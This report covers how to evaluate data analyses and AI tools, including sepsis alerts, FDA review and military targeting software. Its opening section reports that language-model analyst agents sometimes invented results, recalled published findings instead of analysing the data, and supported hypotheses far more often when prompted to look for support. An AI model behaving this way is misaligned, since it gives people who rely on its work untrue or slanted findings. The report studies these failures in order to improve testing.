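Analysts can get different results from the same data even if nobody makes a mistake. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues had 29 teams of researchers analyse the same data to find out whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different but reasonable choices, such as which other variables to adjust for. Nate Breznau and colleagues later found similar variation among 73 teams who studied one question about immigration.

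Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with language-model agents. They gave each agent a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and let it choose its own method. They completed 4,946 runs across three datasets, four models and five sets of instructions. A language-model auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The remaining analyses still gave different results. In the American election survey data, estimates of how watching television news affects the consistency of people's political views ranged from negative to positive.

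Agents whose instructions encouraged them to search for a supportive result supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible made a much smaller difference. Excluding the runs the auditor rejected narrowed the gap but did not close it. The auditor's judgements also need checking, because it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under study. It rejected 18% of that model's runs and 26% to 48% of the others'. Claude may have done better work, or the auditor may have favoured analyses that resembled its own.

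*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found that 86% of agent analyses of the red-card question concluded "yes", compared with 76% of human ones. The human figure is higher than 20 out of 29 because it counts reports that three data scientists rated as leaning towards "yes", whether or not the effect was significant. The agents' conclusions fell into two tight clusters, a moderate "yes" and a weak "no", while the human ones were spread more evenly. The similar totals are weak evidence that agents reason as people do, because the red-card study is famous and some agents in Bertran's pilot runs recalled its published findings instead of analysing the data.

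Very small choices can change the result. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found differences between runs with identical settings, and traced some of the variation to how programs sorted records with the same date, which determined which record counted as first. Using a model to make measurements adds another source of variation. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used eight language models to mark pupils' essays from an education trial, and the estimated benefit of the teaching programme changed substantially depending on which model marked them.

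### Plans, stored code and several analyses

The most direct way to reduce the spread is to set the analysis plan before anyone sees the results. For a ward alert, the plan would state which patients to exclude, how to count repeated readings and how soon after an alert a patient must get worse for it to count as correct. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one of the human teams, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. The plan has to be detailed. In *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Automated Research Reproducibility* (2025), agents tried to reproduce published studies of Alzheimer's disease, and the agents' statistical methods differed somewhat from the originals in every attempt. This may be partly because the prompts left out details from works that the studies cited. A plan also specifies only one of the reasonable methods,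 so agreement between analysts who follow it doesn't show that another method would give the same answer.

Analysts should also store the code, data and software versions. This matters more with agents, because an agent may write a new program each time someone repeats the request, whereas rerunning the stored program normally gives the same result. Stored code will repeat any errors it contains, but other people can inspect it and find them. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have detected the leakage in the civil war studies by reading the papers alone. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts as well, since the wording can change the conclusion.

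Where several methods are reasonable, analysts can list them in advance, run them all and report every result. This prevents anyone from choosing a convenient result afterwards, though it does not reduce the spread of results. If 30% of reasonable analyses support a supplier's claim, a supplier that runs ten independent analyses has a 97% chance of getting at least one favourable result to advertise. Any list of methods will probably be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices identified in the analyses by Bertran's agents fell outside a fixed list of categories, and that one unlisted choice changed a conclusion.

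A hospital could apply this to its alert by running 12 analyses, one for each combination of three rules for excluding patients, two time limits and two ways of counting repeated readings. It should decide beforehand how many must meet the target. If the sensitivity is above 80% in all 12, the result doesn't depend on these choices. If it is above 80% in only five, the hospital needs a clinical reason for preferring those five before it can claim that the alert meets its target.

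## Testing clinical prediction tools in hospitals

A hospital can test a prediction tool in five steps. It checks the developer's evidence, runs the tool on its own past records, runs it silently on current patients, tests it with clinicians in a controlled trial, and monitors it once it is in use. Each step can expose faults that the earlier ones cannot. If the tool contains a language model whose answers vary between runs, the hospital needs to repeat the runs at each step. Hospitals often skip several steps. The history of one American tool for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, shows what they can miss.

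Epic, a health records company, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a sepsis risk score for every patient every 15 minutes, and hospitals chose the score at which it would alert staff.

### Checking the developer's evidence

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, based on three sites. To interpret this figure, a buyer has to know what counted as a case, when the case began and which predictions the developer included. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign in different ways. It also dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who studied the model, said Epic had in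 essence developed it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

These questions are easy to ask, but the answers don't show whether a tool will perform as well in another hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. The pooled AUC for the Deterioration Index was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. It was 0.65 for the first sepsis model, and 0.76 for an index for identifying patients who may need end-of-life care, compared with Epic's 0.89. A buyer with only Epic's AUCs could not have known which of them would be similar at other hospitals.

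### The Michigan study of 2021

The second step, running the tool on local records, can answer that question. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan's academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The study used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%), and the model's AUC was 0.63.

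At an alert threshold of 6, Epic's sepsis prediction model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value 12%. Clinicians had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so the model caught one case without timely treatment for every 38 stays it flagged. These figures count each stay once. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that if staff had reassessed patients at every alert to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments to find each case.

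Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients, and had left out the tuning that hospitals do before switching the model on. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

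The number of false alarms does depend on the threshold, as Epic says, but 6 was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher threshold could only have led to more missed cases. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. The 183 patients are a real potential benefit, but only if staff still respond to alerts after seeing dozens of unhelpful ones. Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients. He did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis.

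### Predictions made before and after treatment

A later Michigan study measured how much the timing matters by calculating the AUC for three periods. It used scores that the model had already produced for about 77,000 adult inpatients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) gives the results.

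| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The likely reason is that the model's inputs included signs of what clinicians already suspected. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and the score jumps at 10:15. A test that uses each patient's highest score counts this as a correct prediction, although it came too late to help because the doctor already suspected sepsis. This is similar to data leakage from billing codes, except that here the information is available to the model at the time of the prediction.

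Using the blood culture as the cut-off may be too strict. Doctors sometimes order a culture as a precaution, and an alert an hour later could still persuade them to start treatment sooner. A hospital should therefore calculate the AUC at more than one cut-off and choose the main one based on what it wants the alert to change. If it wants to find patients whom nobody suspects, the relevant AUC is 0.53, which is barely better than chance.

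### Comparing products on the same patients

A hospital can also use past records to compare competing products on the same patients. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale comparison of six scores described earlier, found that NEWS, a simple paper score, did better than two of the three AI scores, including the Epic Deterioration Index. At the thresholds for moderate and high risk, positive predictive value was at least 20% higher for NEWS than for the Epic index, and more than 60% higher for eCART than for the Epic index.

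The scores also differed in warning time. At the high-risk threshold, the median time from alert to deterioration was 11 hours for eCART, 8 hours for NEWS and 1 hour for the Epic index. Nobody knows the ideal warning time, but one hour leaves staff little time to examine a patient and find a bed in intensive care.

Dana Edelson, the study's lead author, also helped develop eCART, as the author list of *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* shows. This is a reason for other researchers to confirm that eCART ranks first. However, the study does not seem to have understated the Epic index's performance. The index's AUC was 0.81 at Yale, and the outside studies that Patel and colleagues collected include AUCs of 0.83 at Michigan and 0.78 at Vanderbilt.

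### Silent trials and the revised sepsis model

A silent trial runs the software on live patient records but hides its alerts from clinicians, so the alerts can't affect diagnosis or treatment. Past records contain every result that eventually arrived, but in a silent trial the software has only the data recorded so far. The hospital can therefore find out about late laboratory results, broken data feeds and the number of alerts per shift.

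Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates to November 2022, uses a different technique from the original, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They set the model's threshold in each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

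| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a reliable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Most of version 2's alerts were still false, but it was clearly better than version 1, which had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same health systems. Version 2 also largely avoided the timing problem. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

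Excluding some cases made the results look better than they were. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. An alert that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases. A silent trial would show how many patients this affects at a particular hospital, which depends on how fast the hospital takes and processes blood samples.

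At the four health systems, version 2 sent real alerts while version 1 ran silently in the background. The researchers would have preferred to test both silently, but the hospitals relied on sepsis alerts for patient care. The live alerts may have favoured version 2, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the switch to version 2, which suggests that the effect was small.

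A hospital in the same position could first run the new model silently while the old one sends alerts, and then swap their roles. Any bias favours the model that clinicians can see, so a new model that does better in both periods is probably better.

### Trials with clinicians

A silent trial cannot show whether staff respond to an alert or whether patients benefit. Clinicians may ignore the alert, act on it too late, or give antibiotics to people who don't need them. To measure these effects, a hospital has to assign the alert at random to some patients or wards and compare their results with those of the rest. Assigning it by ward is often more practical, because a nurse who gets alerts for one patient may also start watching other patients more closely.

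Without a comparison of this kind, a fall in the death rate is hard to interpret. Epic pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the first sepsis model to a 4% reduction in mortality among sepsis patients. The death rate among diagnosed patients can fall even if no lives are saved. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sepsis patients die, a rate of 10%. If alerts lead doctors to test more people and diagnose another 200 mild cases, who would all have recovered anyway, the rate drops to 8.3%. A randomised trial can avoid this problem by counting deaths among everyone admitted.

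A trial that assigns patients individually needs about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 10% to 9%. Michigan's hospital had 1,345 eligible cases in four months, so it would take nearly seven years to find 27,000, and Epic might replace the model before then. A single hospital can more realistically measure how quickly patients get antibiotics and how many get them unnecessarily, and leave mortality to trials run by several hospitals.

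### Monitoring after the launch

Even a good trial covers only the period in which it took place, and whether a hospital notices later changes depends on the measure it monitors. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms for predicting perioperative mortality* tested models that predict death after surgery, which occurred in about 1% of patients. During the first wave of the pandemic, the trade-off between sensitivity and positive predictive value worsened drastically, but the AUC of at least one type of model hardly changed. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the change. The study came from one centre with few pandemic patients, but the result is plausible because the AUC doesn't measure positive predictive value.

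Performance may also decline slowly. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm in the US Veterans Health Administration* compared risk scores from 2016 and 2018 to measure gradual change, and scores from 2019 and 2020 to isolate the effect of the pandemic. A hospital can use the same design around any event with a known date, such as the introduction of a new laboratory machine.

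A useful alert may appear to get worse because it leads to treatment that prevents the predicted illness. Suppose 30 of every 100 flagged patients would become seriously ill, and early treatment prevents this in 10 of them. The records will then show 20 true alarms, and the positive predictive value will seem to have fallen from 30% to 20%. Withholding a random share of alerts would give a fair measurement, but it would deprive some patients of a useful warning. An easier check is to monitor the inputs and the number of alerts as well, because treatment affects these less than it affects outcomes.

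The hospital should decide in advance who reviews the figures, how often, and what result would make it retrain or switch off the model.

### US device review and planned updates

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including many AI tools, before companies sell them. Some decision-support software does not need this review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a device if it gives recommendations to a health professional, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. The last condition is hard for an opaque model to meet.

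*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026. Under one common route, 510(k), the manufacturer must show that a device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, and laboratory tests alone are sometimes enough. A hospital therefore can't tell from clearance how well the device will work on its own patients.

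Manufacturers generally lock a model once the FDA has authorised it. A predetermined change control plan lets them update it without a new submission each time. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and what effects it expects. For the invented ward alert, a plan might allow yearly retraining on new records with the same inputs, provided sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 80%. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release any version that meets these conditions. Adding a new input or extending the alert to children would still need a new submission.

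The FDA's guidance on these plans is not legally binding. The European Union has no direct equivalent, although its AI Act lets manufacturers describe some future changes in advance.

Once a device is on the market, the FDA relies partly on reports of adverse events. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis of 943 such reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which found the system inadequate, in part because a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), by the Paragon Institute, a US think tank, proposes extra monitoring only for AI devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. That would save effort, but if "unpredictable" means that the same input may give different outputs, it would exclude tools like the first Epic Sepsis Model, which used a fixed formula and still performed badly in hospitals outside Epic's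 own tests.

### AEGIS

AEGIS is an attempt by researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet to turn such plans into rules that a computer can apply. Each time the developer retrains a model, the system tests the new version on a fixed set of cases that the developer never uses for training. It also compares the latest batch of patients with earlier ones. It then makes one of four decisions, checking for the most serious problem first. In the researchers' sepsis test, the main rules were:

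| Decision on the new version | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points lower than in the first approved version |
| Conditional approval, with extra monitoring | A significant shift in 30% to 70% of the inputs, or a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

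A separate ALARM goes off if the version already in use performs badly on the latest patients or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. The worst result is a rejection with an ALARM, which means the current model may be unsafe and there is nothing to replace it with. Under the step-by-step rules in Afdideh and colleagues' March 2026 preprint, a shift in 80% of the inputs would trigger neither conditional approval nor the ALARM, so the thresholds need more work.

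Afdideh and colleagues ran AEGIS through 11 rounds with public records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital, plus some from a second hospital. AEGIS approved the first six versions, which used only data from the first hospital. The researchers then constructed five situations to provoke the other decisions. For example, adding patients from the second hospital led to conditional approval, and heavily corrupted data reduced sensitivity to 42.8% and led to a rejection with an ALARM. As the researchers acknowledge, these rounds show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are good.

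Two of AEGIS's decisions are hard to reconcile. It sent a version with a sensitivity of 70.2% to clinicians for review because the first approved version had reached 72.3%. In the next round it approved a version with a sensitivity of 69.7%, while issuing an ALARM about the older one. The researchers report that a simpler form of their rules, without the ALARM, would have sent the 69.7% version to clinical review too.

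The sepsis model also had a serious flaw. It used data from each patient's whole stay, and one of its strongest predictors was the total time spent in intensive care, which is not known until the patient leaves. The researchers say the model is meant only for trying out the system, not for clinical use.

A more informative test used real differences between the two hospitals. The researchers drew batches of patients from each and checked whether AEGIS detected the change. At the 30% threshold, it never raised a false alarm about patients from the original hospital. It detected every batch of 500 or more from the other hospital, but only 11% of batches of 200 and none of 100 or fewer. A small hospital might therefore wait months for AEGIS to detect a change in its patients. The method also checks only the inputs, so it can miss a change in how those inputs relate to the illness.

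In a second application, AEGIS supervised a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. The measure was the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline, on a scale from 0 to 1. AEGIS rejected the first two versions, approved the next five and rejected the last five. The overlap on the fixed test set rose to 0.742 and then fell to 0.698, while on new batches it rose from 0.694 to 0.931. The later batches may have contained easier scans, or the model may have improved on new types of patient while getting worse on the old ones. If those new patients are the ones a hospital now treats, a fixed test set could lead the hospital to reject the better version.

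### Local validation or shared laboratories

Patel and colleagues, and Wong and colleagues in their 2026 study, recommend that every hospital validate these tools locally. The results support this. The first sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine networked hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. For version 2, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have had a very different sensitivity.

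But many hospitals cannot test these tools well. If a small hospital has 60 sepsis cases a year and the alert catches 36 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 47% to 72%. The hospital also needs people who can extract the records and decide which patients really had sepsis. Large academic centres, which have such staff, carried out most of the studies described here.

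A shared testing laboratory could hold records from many hospitals and test each product once for all of them. It would have enough cases to examine smaller groups of patients and could compare competing products, as the Yale researchers did. It could also require a single definition of sepsis, so developers could no longer choose a convenient one.

One objection is that a laboratory's average result may not apply to a particular hospital. If hospitals train their models locally, the laboratory's copy won't match the model that any of them uses. A laboratory also can't find out how quickly a hospital processes blood samples or how its nurses respond to alerts. If developers pay for the tests, the laboratory has a reason to please them. And if most of its records come from large academic hospitals, the results will be least reliable for the small hospitals that depend on them most.

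The 2026 study of version 2 suggests a compromise. The four health systems used the same definitions and analysis on their own records and pooled only the results, so no patient data left any of them. A shared laboratory could supply the definitions and the program to many hospitals, and small hospitals with similar patients could combine their results. Each hospital would still have to set its own threshold and run the tool silently before switching it on. Even a small hospital could count the alerts and check that the inputs arrive on time in a few weeks, because neither task requires diagnoses.

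## Testing targeting and weapon systems in armed forces

An army testing software that recognises tanks or proposes targets has far fewer realistic cases to work with than a hospital testing a sepsis alert, which has a steady supply of patients. The hospital usually learns within days which patients became ill, while the army may never learn whether a particular output was right. The army also faces an opponent who is trying to make the software fail.

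### What changes when there is an enemy

An enemy can deliberately cause distribution shift by adapting to a system. Suppose a recognition program correctly labels 95% of ordinary vehicles but only 40% of vehicles under a new camouflage net. While the enemy has nets on one vehicle in ten, the program's overall accuracy is 89.5%. If the enemy notices that covered vehicles survive and puts nets on eight in ten, accuracy falls to 51% with the same software. Testers therefore need people who play the enemy and keep looking for ways to fool the program, though the test will cover only the tricks those people think of.

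Live trials are scarce because each one needs a range, crews, targets and sometimes an expensive missile. If a weapon succeeds in all of 20 trials, the calculation behind the 3/n rule shows with 95% confidence only that its success rate is above 86%, because 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861. One miss in the 20 would lower that limit to 78%. Showing a success rate above 95% at the same confidence level would take 59 successes in a row, and showing one above 99% would take 299.

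The calculation also assumes that all 20 trials took place under similar conditions. If the testers ran five trials by day, five at night, five in snow and five under radio jamming, the five successes in snow support only the claim that the success rate in snow is above 55%.

After a strike, drone footage may show a destroyed building but not who was inside. Suppose investigators review 100 strikes on suspected command posts, confirm that 60 hit the right target and 10 did not, and cannot resolve the other 30. The true share of correct targets could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Reporting 60 out of 70, or 86%, would assume that the unresolved strikes resemble the resolved ones, which is doubtful if the hardest strikes to resolve are those on houses and other places where civilians may have been. Investigators also learn little about targets the software overlooked, since they don't examine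 places that nobody flagged or struck.

Secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the armed forces to check how well a targeting system has been tested. University researchers were able to test Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's records and publish the result, but outsiders have no comparable access to a targeting system's images and strike records.

Finally, the software may change after the test. A supplier can replace a language model within months, whereas a missile's warhead stays much the same for years. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that this makes the traditional single test before deployment obsolete.

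### Developmental and operational tests

In the United States, a new weapon normally goes through a developmental test first. Government and supplier engineers check whether the design meets its specification, for example whether a sensor can track a moving vehicle at five kilometres. Ordinary troops then use the weapon in an operational test. A recognition program might pass the developmental test on clear images but fail the operational one because the video link keeps dropping or the crew has no time to look at the screen.

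US law requires major weapon programmes to complete an operational test before full production. In 1983, Congress created an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to oversee these tests and report to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), she and Representative Donald Norcross recall the scandals behind that decision, including the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office provides a second judgement because the military service that wants a weapon has an interest in a good result.

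Some programmes use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route that skips many of the usual steps. The office's staff told auditors that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

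The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires an additional review for autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Tests must show that such a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. If engineers change the software after the operational test, they must test the weapon again to check that its safety features still work.

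Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, senior officials review a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon, most of them defensive. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists supervised systems that protect bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, for example by intercepting a wave of incoming missiles. It also lists systems that use non-lethal force against equipment. These exemptions are practical, because a person may not have time to approve each shot at an incoming missile.

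The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive most of the review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole and quotes a spokesperson's 2019 statement that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or every weapon that met them had received a waiver. Only the first explanation would be harmless, and the statement doesn't show which is correct.

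CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Testers who cite the directive should therefore give the date of the version they used.

### The legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Department of Defense policy requires legal reviews of new weapons. The waiver for urgent military need does not cover this review.

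Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask, among other things, whether troops can direct it at a military target. They can answer this for a rifle from its design and ordinary accuracy tests, but for an opaque recognition system they need to know how often it mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, and in what light and weather. Their review can't be much more reliable than its test data. If the supplier later retrains the model, their conclusion may rest on error rates that no longer apply.

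### Which steps cover a tool that recommends targets

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its software finds, tracks or ranks possible targets but an operator selects the ones to attack. Such a weapon is subject to the directive's testing rules but not to the senior review. A separate analysis platform such as Maven may not count as a weapon system, even though its output can determine what a weapon hits.

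| Step | Source of the requirement | Autonomous weapon | Tool that recommends targets to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental test | Department policy | Yes | Usually, if the department buys it through a formal programme |
| Operational test | Law, for major programmes | Yes, if it is a major programme | Only if it is a major programme or the department otherwise requires one |
| Senior review | Directive 3000.09 | Yes, apart from exemptions and waivers | No, as long as a person selects the targets |
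| Legal review | Department policy; treaty law for parties to the protocol | Yes | Yes if it is part of a weapon, otherwise open to dispute |

CSIS wants to close this gap by treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. An error early in the sequence can be as deadly as a faulty missile. If a tool gives the wrong coordinates and an officer approves them, the missile may work perfectly and still kill the wrong people. But the kill chain also includes maps, databases and communication links, and the department can't put every update to them through a senior review. It could limit the review to changes that affect which targets the software proposes or how it ranks them.

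The distinction between recommending and selecting targets may also become harder to maintain. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine under which AI could in future start actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a person is always involved in critical decisions. Both can be true, since the doctrine concerns future use and the statement describes present practice. But if a future system proceeds unless someone objects within ten seconds, it would be hard to argue that the person selected the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and recommends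 tightening the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

Some members of Congress want firmer rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. It would also require the department to report incidents to Congress and share details of its safety tests. Senator Adam Schiff's bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 4697*, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons too, which are closer to the tools that armed forces use most.

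### Britain and NATO

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, which obliges it to review the legality of new weapons. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI across the ministry, including systems that are not weapons. Under such a policy, a tool that recommends targets is subject to scrutiny even if it does not fire a weapon.

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI require systems to be tested for a well-defined use throughout their lives. A program that passed tests for counting parked aircraft would need new tests before anyone used it to identify vehicles in a city. However, the principles set no minimum accuracy or number of trials, and they rely on NATO's or member states' own certification procedures. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, about six months after setting out its requirements. If their national standards differ,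 two members using the platform could have different evidence for trusting the same target list.

### What is known about recognition accuracy

There is little published evidence on how well military software recognises targets. The figures quoted for Maven (roughly 60%) and Lavender (90%) mean different things depending on whether they are positive predictive values or sensitivities. If the positive predictive value is low, analysts have false labels to reject, whereas if the sensitivity is low, they have to look for tanks the software missed, with no indication on the screen of where those are.

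A buyer would also need to know the date of the test, the type of object, the sensor and the weather. Software that averages 60% might recognise 90% of objects in a clear desert but only 30% in snow, which could make it useful in one campaign and dangerous in another. It is just as important to compare the software with trained analysts. If they recognise 85% of the same objects in the same images, the software is worse at recognition, although it may still help by scanning a hundred times as many images. If they recognise only 55% because the images are poor, the software's 60% is an improvement.

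The fairest test would compare analysts working alone with analysts using the software, on the same images and with the same time limit. This would show whether the software's correct labels help analysts more than its wrong labels mislead them. The comparison described earlier, between about 20 people using Maven and a cell of more than 2,000, doesn't show this because it measured only the amount of work. It comes from a 2024 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

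Language models raise separate problems, including false answers. Kane and Chaudhry cite the 2025 HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models answered between 27% and 85% of short factual questions falsely. When asked about things that don't exist, the models invented answers up to 94% of the time. Newer models may do better. These figures are a reason to test a model in its military role, but they don't show how often it would propose a wrong target, because the benchmark's questions have little in common with reading a satellite image.

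A test of a targeting system has to reproduce the pace of real operations. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds. A hypothetical cell of 20 people, working in two shifts of ten, would have had about 14 minutes of staff time per target for all tasks, including checking for civilians. If the same cell reviewed 50 targets a day in an exercise, it would have nearly five hours for each. Good results at that pace would be weak evidence of how the cell would perform on the first day of a war, when automation bias is more likely to affect the staff.

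### The test office after the cuts

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate redundant work and functions that the law doesn't require, and to reduce its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examined the results of the order, which cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time. By January 2026, the figure had risen to 45.

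The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Staff cuts don't explain every removal, because some programmes had finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and the office judged that some no longer needed oversight. The workload still rose, from about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts to almost six just afterwards, and was nearly four once the office had 45 posts.

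Staff told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. This matters for AI because jamming and deception are obvious ways to attack it. The office also lost access to its test data for about two months when work stopped on the contract with the institute that stores the data. Cuts to secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

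GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a serious fault because of the cuts, so the evidence so far concerns a higher risk rather than actual harm. Such a weapon would also be hard to find quickly, because an office that examines fewer tests will record fewer faults even if the weapons are no better.

People outside the government can also check less now. Warren and Norcross wrote that by 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. They argue that the law requires an unclassified version of these reports. The reports seldom had enough detail to replicate a test, but they showed whether an operational test took place and what problems it found.

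### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

In October 2026, GAO published a second report, on whether the department follows its own principles for responsible AI. A 2021 memorandum sets out six tenets, which include verification and monitoring in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department expects its staff to implement the tenets, although they are not binding instructions.

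GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten projects out of more than 300, including tools that identify targets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) reports that a majority had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets.

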